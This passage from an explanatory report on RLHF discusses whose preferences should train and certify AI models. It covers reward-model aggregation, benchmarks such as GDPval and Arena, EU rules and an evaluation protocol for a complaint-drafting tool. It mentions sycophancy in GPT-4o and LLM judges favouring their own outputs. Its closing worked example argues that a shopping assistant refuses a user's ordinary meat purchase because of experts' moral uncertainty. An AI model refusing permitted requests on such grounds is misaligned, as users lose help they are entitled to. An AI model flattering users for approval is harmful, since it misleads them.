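Old data sets often don't record evaluators' roles, so some researchers try to infer the missing information. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that infers a hidden variable for each user and makes the reward depend on it. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that when evaluators' types are unknown, choices between two responses are not enough and three-way preferences are necessary. Most existing preference data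 would not meet that requirement. Asking each new evaluator for their role is much easier than inferring it afterward.

### A separate reward model for each role

A developer that knows the roles can also train one reward model on customers' labels and another on lawyers', then combine their scores:

combined score = w × customers' score + (1 − w) × lawyers' score

The weight is now an explicit number that the developer can change without collecting more labels. Meta varied such a weight in its experiment with hearts, and OpenAI faced a similar decision when it added thumbs ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o.

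Each role needs enough labels to train its own reward model, which is a problem for supervisors because their labels are usually the scarcest. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) proposes having the groups' reward models share part of their internal representation, so that a small group's model can also learn from the larger group's labels. The developer also has to pay to train and store several models.

The scores may not be comparable either, because a Bradley–Terry score depends on how consistently people choose as well as on how much they care. Suppose the customers would choose A 90% of the time if they paid attention, but half of their choices are random clicks, so they choose A 70% of the time, as in the example. For A to win on average score, the customers must then have 62% of the weight. If they paid attention, 39% would be enough. A developer that sets w to one half may think it is treating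 the groups equally when it is giving more influence to the more careful one.

Shirali and colleagues nevertheless recommend separate reward models as the practical option when roles are known. They average the models' scores, use the averages to relabel the comparisons, and train the language model on the new labels with DPO.

They also found that a developer can skip the separate models by having one person of each type label every pair and keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. In the example with two replies, a customer and a lawyer would both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The logarithm of 0.14/0.24 is −0.54, which equals the customers' 0.85 minus the lawyers' 1.39, so the unanimous choices are enough to average the two groups' scores.

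The drawback is that the developer would throw away the other 62% of the pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of evaluator, any such direct method must discard every pair on which evaluators disagree if it is to find the right answer reliably.

The researchers tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter model, using three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model trained on unanimous labels matched the true average preference in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. For DPO, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. However, the researchers discarded no pairs because they kept simulating choices for each one until all three types agreed, which a company could not do with real customers and lawyers.

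Choosing the weights is partly a moral question (see "Arguments over whose judgment should count"). Coyne argues, for example, that weighting groups makes little sense if raters are only applying the developer's standards, but may be appropriate if the raters represent a population.

### A chosen jury of simulated raters

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose the evaluators instead of a weight. Their system predicts how each individual rater in a data set would judge a new item, much as a film service predicts how a subscriber will rate a film. It reaches a verdict in four steps:

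1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying the traits of each juror.
2. The system picks raters from the data set who match those traits and predicts each one's score.
3. It averages the scores to get that jury's verdict.
4. It repeats this with many juries that fit the same description, and takes the median verdict.

In the example with two replies, a jury of seven customers and five lawyers would give A an expected 49% of the votes, while eight customers and four lawyers would give it 53%. The jury's make-up still weights the roles, but a shop manager would probably find it easier to discuss the number of lawyers on a jury than the value of w. The system also shows how often juries of the same make-up disagree.

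Gordon and colleagues tested the method on the toxicity of social media comments. They used about 108,000 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280 raters. An ordinary model that made one prediction for everyone was off from an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average. Adding the rater's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding the rater's identity reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from information about individuals, so a system that treated all lawyers as one typical lawyer would lose much of this benefit.

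The researchers also asked online moderators to design juries. Across the 16 juries they analysed, the verdict on whether a comment was toxic differed from the ordinary model's for an average of 13.6% of comments. Raters had disagreed more about these comments than about the others. But the jury system also predicts ratings more accurately than the ordinary model, so some verdicts might have changed even with a jury that matched the original raters. The changes also don't show that the new verdicts are better.

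The method needs several labels from each rater and a record of every trait the developer might want to specify. There may be too few raters with a rare combination of traits to fill a jury seat. Detailed trait records also threaten raters' privacy, and a careless or biased developer can choose a bad jury.

Using the system for roles is also difficult because a person's role can change from one reply to the next. Everyone in the toxicity data set rated comments as an outsider, so their traits stayed the same throughout. A customer, however, is a recipient only for replies to her own complaints. If the system learned her preferences from those replies, it would have to infer from them how she would judge a reply to someone else. Gordon and colleagues did not test this, and they suggest medical decisions only as a future use.

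*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses a jury of LLM judges, chosen for each item by their predicted reliability, and combines their scores. This jury agreed with human experts more than single judges or fixed juries did. But the system learns what counts as reliable from human labels, so a jury trained to match experts would not represent customers, even if more LLMs were added.

### Protecting the worst-served group

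Some methods try to prevent any group from doing very badly. The one that Chakraborty and colleagues propose looks for the language model π that maximises

the lowest of F₁(π), F₂(π), …

where F₁ is the average score that the first group's reward model gives to the language model's outputs, F₂ is the second group's, and so on. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies. The size of each group no longer matters, except that a small one supplies less data.

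The method requires the developer to know only which labels came from the same person, not which group each person belongs to. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the labels from the people assigned to it, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. The groups it finds may not correspond to roles, and could just as well divide people by whether they like bullet points.

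The procedure assigned every simulated user to the correct group after four rounds when the two groups were equal in size. Chakraborty and colleagues then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. In three tests, answers from the worst-group method won 56–60% of comparisons by the smaller group's standards. Answers from the method using a single reward model, trained on users in a 10:1 ratio, won 45–46%.

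That comparison overstates the benefit, because the worst-group method seems to have been trained on users split evenly across groups. A single reward model trained on an even split won 52–54%, so balancing the labels accounts for much of the improvement. With only 50 test questions, each of these figures could be off by more than ten points.

Comparing scores between groups is a more basic difficulty. Adding ten points to every customer score would not change any predicted choice, but it would make the lawyers look worse off whatever the model wrote. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this kind of arbitrariness. Maximising the lowest score does not avoid it, so the developer has to decide what counts as equal treatment before identifying the worst-served group.

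Ramesh and colleagues compare how badly the model predicts each group's choices, instead of comparing raw scores. Their training method increases the weight on whichever group has the largest accumulated error, then updates the language model using the new weights. The method requires a group label for each evaluator. On data from surveys of global opinion, it improved results for the groups on which the model did worst.

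However, some groups are inherently harder to predict. In the example with two replies, even a perfect model would have an average log loss of 0.61 for the customers, compared with 0.50 for the lawyers, because the customers are more evenly divided. The method would keep shifting weight to the customers even after predictions of their choices could no longer improve. If those choices were partly random, the added weight would go to noise. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they explore a compromise between average and worst-group performance.

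Focusing only on the worst-served group may not be the best way to help it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared four ways of combining rewards from separate groups: taking the lowest, the average or the highest, or adjusting the groups' weights during training. With one type of reward, adjusting the weights gave the worst-served group better results than taking the lowest reward. With the other types, it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

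### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can also predict how much evaluators will disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to give each output a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number. The chance that A beats B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A reply that customers love and lawyers hate could have the same mean as a bland one but a much larger σ. The developer can inspect such replies, or avoid them by choosing outputs according to a pessimistic estimate of their score. The method works on ordinary comparisons and needs no record of who made them.

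Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's published data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted the probability of each of several possible scores did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers compared its average scores, but only 13.4% when they used pessimistic estimates. With the pessimistic estimates, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

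The two sets of raters in that test followed conflicting instructions, which probably made their disagreement unusually easy to detect. Many other tests of these methods use simulated groups with equally clear differences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), for example, divides 60 simulated raters into groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers and has them follow their group's preference 80–85% of the time. The preferences of real customers and lawyers would overlap more, and members of each group would disagree with one another.

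In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied real disagreements in MultiPref, where experts and crowdworkers often disagreed about individual answers (see the previous section), and in HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each response. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to taste or unclear requests, and relatively few to mistakes.

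They measured how often each reward model predicted annotators' choices and how well it could detect strong disagreement. On the second measure, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1.

| Reward model | Choices predicted (MultiPref / HelpSteer2) | Disagreement detected (MultiPref / HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority choices | 66.3% / 68.3% | 0.46 / 0.48 |
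| Mean and spread, 2023 method | 53.3% / 57.4% | 0.55 / 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues' method | 66.4% / 68.4% | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | – / 65.9% | – / 0.65 |

The ordinary reward model was no better than guessing at detecting disagreement, and training it on every individual label did not help. The 2023 method detected a little of the disagreement but became much worse at predicting choices. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by also using ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, which the earlier method ignored. To train their version, a developer needs several people's judgments of each pair and must keep them separate instead of storing only the majority choice.

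Even the best result, 0.65, means that if one divisive pair and one pair people agreed on were chosen at random, the reward model would rank the divisive pair as more divisive only about 65% of the time. A wide spread also can't show who disagrees with whom. The kettle shop might learn that a reply is controversial, but it would need to know the evaluators' roles to tell whether the customers or the lawyers objected.

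## Choosing evaluators for benchmarks, releases and certification

After training a model, a developer has to decide whether it is good enough to release. Asking the evaluators who supplied the training labels is convenient because they already know the task, but it is risky because the model was trained to produce outputs those particular people approve of. If they overlooked a fault during training, they can overlook it again in the final test.

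### When the same evaluators train and test a model

The contractors who rate drafts for the kettle shop don't know its refund policy, so they may prefer drafts that promise a refund at once. Training on their choices makes such promises more common. If the same contractors then test the model, its score goes up, and the developer learns about the problem only when managers start deleting the promises.

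A small calculation shows how misleading the score can be. Suppose a rater's score for a draft is its real quality plus an error, such as a bias toward confident promises, and that the two vary independently and by the same amount. The developer generates 16 drafts for each complaint and keeps the one with the highest score. With one point equal to a standard deviation of quality, the chosen draft will score about 2.5 points above the average draft, half from quality and half from error. New raters with the same bias would report the full 2.5 points, while raters with unrelated errors would report 1.25. Training is more complex than picking the best of 16 drafts, but it rewards errors in the same way.

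Hiring new evaluators is therefore not enough if they come from the same pool and follow the same guidelines. The certifying evaluators need to know something the training evaluators didn't, or have something different at stake. For example, a manager who knows the refund policy would notice the promises. OpenAI lacked this safeguard when it let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

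The training evaluators still belong in the test, because their ratings show whether training achieved its aim. If the contractors' ratings rise while the managers' fall, the developer knows that the model has learned something the managers object to, which ratings from one group alone would not reveal.

Certifying evaluators can also lose their independence without labelling any training data, because a developer that adjusts a model after every failed test gradually fits it to those evaluators. Repeated testing also gives an inadequate model more chances to pass by luck. If it has a 10% chance of passing one test, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A certificate means much more if the developer discloses the number of attempts and each attempt used new test material.

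### GDPval: graders from the same occupation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task would take about seven hours. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished work and often some reference files.

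The published results use 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more pieces of work without being told who or what produced them. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about a year of full-time work for one person.

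The graders could sometimes guess which model they were reading. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The researchers removed model names from filenames but left the style and content alone.

Patwardhan and colleagues score a loss for the model as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. They measure agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so if one grader chooses a tie and the other a win, their agreement is 50%. By this measure, agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5.

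The five-point gap makes the automated grader look closer to the experts than it was, because some agreement happens by chance. Two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time if they never called a tie, and about 56% if they used all three verdicts equally often. Once chance agreement is subtracted, the automated grader agreed with experts between two thirds and three quarters as much as experts agreed with one another. It also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. The researchers link this to models' tendency to favour their own answers, and they recommend using human experts where possible.

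Even perfectly reliable graders would leave some uncertainty, because 220 tasks are only a sample of professional work. With one independent judgment per task and a true win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 220) = 0.066

or about ±6.6 percentage points. Nine judgments per task reduce this, but by less than you might expect, because judgments of the same task tend to agree. Treating the 71% as agreement between win-or-lose verdicts, the margin would fall to about ±4.6 points. With unlimited graders it would still be about ±4.3, and reducing it further would take more tasks.

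The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human professionals. The result is compatible with parity by either margin.

These graders have relevant training, but they are neither the client who asked for the work nor the manager who would answer for it. They chose the better piece of work, which doesn't establish whether either piece is fit to use. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work and considered 23% of it better than the human's and 29% unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example by insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. Most of the rest was acceptable but weaker than the human's. A win rate counts catastrophic work and slightly weaker work equally as losses, although a manager would care far more about the catastrophic work.

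The requests were also unusually complete. Graders rated 89% of them well specified, whereas real clients often leave the professional to find out what they want. When the researchers cut an earlier set of requests to an average of 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to infer the missing context. A client who knows that context might also have judged the original work differently.

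Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives more recent scores on the same tasks. The scores are Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on another scale. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. A nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance.

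The ratings come from blind comparisons between models, with one DeepSeek model's rating fixed at 1,600. They don't measure how often a model now beats a human professional, so they aren't a continuation of the experts' win rates.

### Public votes on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses visitors to its website as evaluators. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor writes a request and reads answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can pick a winner, call it a tie or reject both answers. The site then reveals the models' names and adds the vote to a public ranking.

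Arena voters are recipients in that they wrote the request, but they may have no use for the answer. Someone comparing chatbots for fun can ask about a cracked kettle without owning one. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data also reflect people's decisions to use Arena and to vote. No supervisor is involved, so an answer that would get a manager into trouble can win if it reads well.

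Developers can also learn to do well on Arena. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues, which found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company submits ten equally good versions whose ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones, which gave their developers more data to tune on.

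Close rankings can depend on very few voters, as the title of *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) indicates. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) finds the MT-Bench ranking much more robust than those from public voting, and attributes this to its smaller size and expert annotators. The size may matter more than the expertise. MT-Bench has 3,355 judgments of six models, or about 220 per pair of models. The Arena data in the same study have 57,477 judgments of 64 models, or fewer than 30 per pair, and the gaps between adjacent models are much smaller with 64 models in the ranking.

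### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should and shouldn't include. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points, and a reviewer or a model marks whether the reply meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

Suppose someone writes that they have chest pain. The criteria might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtract 8 for naming a diagnosis without an examination. A reply that tells them to call an ambulance and names a diagnosis, but doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted, gets 2 out of 15 possible points, or 13%.

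This method applies physicians' judgment to thousands of replies without requiring physicians to read them all. It also shows which faults lowered a model's score, which a vote can't do. But the physicians must decide in advance what matters, so their criteria can miss unexpected faults. The people in the conversations don't rate the replies, so a high score is no evidence that a patient would understand the advice or feel able to follow it. It also doesn't show that a clinician would sign the reply, since clinicians reject drafts for reasons that an outside physician might not share.

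OpenAI uses a related test, HealthBench Professional, to compare new models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, reports that the new model scored 63.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (60.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (60.5%). OpenAI runs the test, and its own GPT-5.4 model graded the responses. Written criteria leave an LLM judge less room for favouritism than an open question about which reply is better, but a buyer would still have good reason to want another company's model, or physicians, to grade a sample.

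### An imagined client in the Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a recipient's standard. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and architectural plans, most of them bought from the freelancers who did the work. Trained workers and subject experts compared an AI agent's version with the freelancer's and decided whether "a reasonable client" would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. Three people judged each project by majority vote.

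In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so the score is mainly useful for showing how such a test behaves. The six agents' published rates correspond to six, five, five, four, three and two successes out of 240 projects. A ranking based on such small numbers is mostly luck. The researchers therefore also had evaluators compare pairs of agents, which distinguished between the two even when both had failed.

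Evaluators agreed on acceptance 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly everything. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, so the figure is not evidence of better agreement than GDPval's 71%. When evaluators chose between two agents' work, with ties allowed, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

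The evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each decision, while the median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. That is enough time to notice an empty file or a video that lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but probably not to find a subtle error in an engineering drawing. The researchers checked every success a second time but did not report doing the same for every rejection, so any remaining mistakes are more likely to lower the agents' scores than to raise them.

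Nobody in the test was spending their own money. A real client might accept flawed work because the deadline is tomorrow, or reject good work because they have changed their mind. The test also excludes projects that require talking to the client, although many freelancers learn what to deliver from those conversations. Earlier research on described users, covered in the section on rating transcripts, suggests that imagining the client is a weak substitute for being the client.

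### How far the rankings agree

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) gives several models' scores on two of these tests. The GDPval scores are from an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's ratings.

| Model | GDPval-AA v2 rating | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,760 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,748 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,593 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,592 | 55.7% |
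| GPT-5.5 | 1,494 | 49.5% |

The order is identical, but four of the five models are OpenAI's. Sol, Terra and Luna are the expensive, mid-priced and cheap versions of the same generation, and should rank in that order on almost any test.

Rankings agree less when the models are closer together and come from different companies. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, scores a change to a software project on whether a maintainer would merge it, which is a supervisor's standard. OpenAI's September announcement lists both FrontierCode and HealthBench Professional scores for six models. The two tests put 10 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order, for a Kendall correlation of 0.33. GPT-6 Astra came first on health and third on code, although only 0.2 points separated the top three on code. Claude Opus 5 came second on code and fifth on health.

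The newer GDPval ratings show a similar mismatch. Claude Fable 5 beat both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional, but Artificial Analysis's top 15 entries for professional tasks include Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 and not Fable 5.

None of this isolates the effect of the evaluator's role, because the tests also cover different subjects, and a model may be better at medicine than at programming. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, though. If the leading models rank in a different order from one test to another, the buyer should look for a test that resembles the intended use.

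How people use a model provides another check. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Mokski and Sarkar examined whether business departments used OpenAI's strongest models more when those models improved at the department's kind of work on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. Usage also depends on price, habit and what the employer allows, so a weak correlation doesn't mean the experts were wrong about quality.

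### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override or stop them. An organisation that uses such a system must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover what overseers can do once the system is in use, not whether they judged its outputs good beforehand.

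The Act comes closest to specifying whose judgment counts in its rules on remote biometric identification. These rules provide a check on individual outputs by requiring at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's own high-risk list, the provider carries out this assessment itself. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's usual assessment, which often involves an outside body. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand and that suit the intended purpose, but it can largely choose the measures and who makes the judgments behind them.

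Most of these requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice are expected to bring in independent outside evaluators for the most capable general-purpose models, with some exceptions. These evaluators assess severe risks, such as help with building weapons, rather than the quality of everyday writing such as letters.

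Medical device regulators separate two questions that AI benchmarks often mix. Clinical evidence addresses whether a device is safe and works, while usability testing addresses whether the intended users can operate it without dangerous mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 usability guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each user group, and generally not the manufacturer's employees. If a problem affects one user in ten, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing it. The tests record what people do as well as what they think, so a device can fail even if users like it.

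None of these rules specifies whose judgment of output quality should count. A developer could follow all of them and still measure quality with hired raters, its own staff or an LLM judge. A tool that drafts replies to complaints about kettles isn't on the EU's high-risk list anyway, so its developer and the shops would have to decide for themselves whose judgment to use.

### A protocol for the complaint-drafting tool

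Suppose a retail chain is deciding whether to give the drafting tool to managers in all its shops. Hired contractors supplied the comparisons used to train the model. Before generating any test drafts, the chain writes down who will answer each question, what counts as a pass and what happens if the tool doesn't pass.

| Question | Evaluators | Pass mark | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the draft misstate the customer's rights? | Consumer lawyers, on 300 drafts | No serious errors | No release |
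| Would you send this with minor edits at most? | Managers, on 200 drafts | 75% | No release |
| Do managers catch bad drafts? | The same managers, on 40 drafts with planted errors | 32 caught | A second person checks every reply |
| Did the reply settle your complaint? | 1,000 customers, half of them answered with the tool's help | At most 2 points below the old process | Return to the old process |
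| Is the draft clear and polite? | New hired raters, on 200 drafts | None | Improve the wording after release |

The lawyers and managers have supplied no training data for the model, and the developer has never seen the test complaints. The lawyers check the tool first, then the managers, then the customers, so no customer receives a reply from a tool that has failed an earlier check. Staff remove the drafts with planted errors before any replies are sent.

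The pass marks need to allow for chance. If the lawyers find no serious errors in 300 drafts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. For a chain that answers 20,000 complaints a year, that is up to 200 drafts with serious errors. If managers caught four in five, about 40 would reach customers. The chain should decide in advance whether it can accept that number. If it can't, it needs more drafts in the lawyers' test or better checks by managers.

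The customer test is less precise. If about 70% of customers are satisfied under either process, comparing two groups of 500 gives a margin of error of roughly ±5.7 points, so the real drop could be nearly 8 points when the measured drop is 2. Two groups of 2,000 would reduce the margin to ±2.8. Some customers will ignore the survey, so the chain also counts how many in each group complain again within a month.

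For each complaint, the chain keeps the original draft, the manager's edited version and the customer's answer together. It can then see whether the draft or the manager's changes pleased customers.

An evaluation should never average the scores from different groups of evaluators, because the average can hide serious errors. Suppose 90% of customers are satisfied with the drafts, managers would send 80% of them, and lawyers find 95% free of serious errors. The average of 88% seems good, but one draft in 20 tells customers something false about their rights.

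The chain also agrees on how to settle conflicts before anyone has results to defend:

1. Lawyers decide whether a statement about the law is acceptable, even if managers and customers like the draft.
2. If managers reject something that customers want, such as an immediate refund, the managers' decision stands for that reply. The chain records the disagreement, because the fault may lie with its refund policy.
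3. If they disagree only about tone or length, customers' preferences decide.
4. One named executive can overrule a failed test, but must give written reasons before the release.

If the tool fails, the developer may fix it and try again with new complaints. The final report lists every attempt.

After release, the developer will probably want to train the next version on managers' edits. That should make the drafts more useful to managers, but then the managers whose edits were used can no longer be the only ones to approve that version. The chain therefore sets aside a few shops whose edits never go to the developer.

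## Arguments over whose judgment should count

A retail chain can decide for itself whether its lawyers or its customers have the final say on a drafted apology. The developer of a chatbot used by millions of people will find it harder to justify its choice of whose judgment counts, because the people affected did not choose the developer and disagree about what a good answer is. Users, experts, developers and the general public all have some claim to decide, and the strength of each claim depends partly on what a rater's choice is supposed to contribute.

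### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three views of what raters do. On the *extension* view, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. If the designers want a calm reply and a rater picks an excited one, they can overrule her, because her job was to choose as they would.

On the *evidence* view, raters may know something the designers don't. A pharmacist's choice is evidence about the right dose of a drug, and a teenager's is evidence about which jokes teenagers find offensive. Designers who ignore such evidence are irrational, though they can reject it if they have better evidence.

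On the *authority* view, raters have some right to decide, whether or not they are correct. A lone contractor has no such right. Coyne suggests that a group could gain this right if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to accept its decisions. He compares this group to a "mini-legislature".

The three views lead to different ways of collecting preference data.

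| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's standards | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
| What to ask | Which output fits company policy? | Is this true, given what you know? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
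| How to check the labels | Compare them with the designers' labels and with one another | Compare them with one another | Don't treat disagreement as error | Don't treat disagreement as error |
| How to combine them | Majority | Majority | Keep the share on each side | By a rule the developer can defend as fair |

Majority voting suits factual questions because raters' mistakes can cancel out. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each rater is right 60% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others, the majority of 11 raters will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time.

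Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, although weaker versions exist. They add that a panel of experts could use the same theorem, so it doesn't favour the public over experts.

A majority label hides how widely a community shares a judgment, which is what a study of its standards is meant to measure. A joke that 55% of people find offensive would get the same label as one that 95% find offensive.

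### Why some combinations fail

A developer might want raters who are loyal, knowledgeable and representative, but Coyne argues that most combinations of these qualities are self-defeating. Suppose 60% of a company's representative panel share its staff's view about a certain kind of request. If the company then drops half of those who disagree, support for the staff's view rises to 75%, and the company can no longer claim that the panel represents the public.

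Extension and evidence also conflict, because raters can't follow both the designers' opinion and the facts when the two differ. The conflict doesn't arise when the designers themselves want to follow the facts or the community's standards. They should then choose raters who know those facts or standards.

Evidence and authority are more compatible. Coyne, following the philosopher David Estlund, says people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get at the truth and because the jurors were picked at random.

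Coyne finds minor conflicts in the two early projects described in the section on hired raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, which is plainly extension, yet they also asked applicants to say which groups' sensitivities they could recognise. Anthropic let its raters interpret helpfulness for themselves but discussed hard cases with them, which made their judgments less independent. OpenAI could reply that recruiting people who could recognise offence served its researchers' own aim, because they wanted to avoid offending those groups. Coyne allows for cases like this but doubts that this aim explains what OpenAI did.

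Vague instructions can lead raters to judge by different standards without anyone intending it. OpenAI told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whether they should judge this by the company's standards, their own or the public's. Raters may have chosen differently, and Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains why they so often disagree.

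Buyl and colleagues compare raters with judges, who must also weigh conflicting principles. Unlike judges, raters have no precedents to work with and no higher courts that can correct them. Their choices can influence millions of conversations as soon as the developer releases the model.

A company can also misdescribe its raters' role to the public. If it advertises that ordinary people decided how its chatbot behaves, but it picked the questions and overruled the answers it disliked, it may seem less responsible for any harm than it is. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

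### What users can claim

Steingrüber and Baum discuss the argument that people know better than experts what is good for them, so an AI system will serve them better if they have a say in how it behaves. They note that supporters must still show that people would be better off than if experts chose for them, and must answer critics who point to elections in which people seem to have voted against their own interests. In the sycophancy experiments described earlier, users gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to repair a relationship, which suggests that approval is weak evidence of benefit, at least for personal advice.

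But a user's claim rests on her right to decide as well as on her knowledge of what is good for her. The customer with the cracked kettle may send the shop an angry letter, even if a calmer one would get her money back sooner, because the letter is hers. This right is a kind of authority, although it doesn't come from representing anyone. Coyne's paper concerns hired raters and doesn't discuss it.

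A user's authority over a chatbot covers only her own conversation. A developer could therefore treat her instructions as binding during that conversation, but treat her thumbs-up only as evidence when using it to train a model for everyone else. Even millions of clicks don't amount to a public vote, because the people who click are not a representative sample and don't know what they are voting on.

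### Experts on facts and experts on values

Experts have the best claim to decide factual questions, such as whether a drafted letter misstates consumer law, and a weaker claim to decide questions of value. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and about whether such questions have correct answers, so an ethicist usually can't prove that her view should prevail. Steingrüber and Baum describe this as a gap in justification, which supporters of democratic methods hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say.

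Experts could respond with a method for acting under moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", from the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. This method weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and picks the action with the highest average value.

Suppose experts are deciding whether an AI shopping assistant should buy meat for its user. They think there is a 70% chance that buying meat is fine, which they value at +1, and a 30% chance that it is seriously wrong, which they value at −10. They value refusing at 0. The average value of buying is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, so the assistant should refuse, even though the experts think buying meat is probably fine. If they had valued the serious wrong at −2, the average would be +0.1 and the assistant should buy it. This method makes the experts' values explicit, but someone who doesn't share those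 values has little reason to accept the result.

### Developers and the option to go elsewhere

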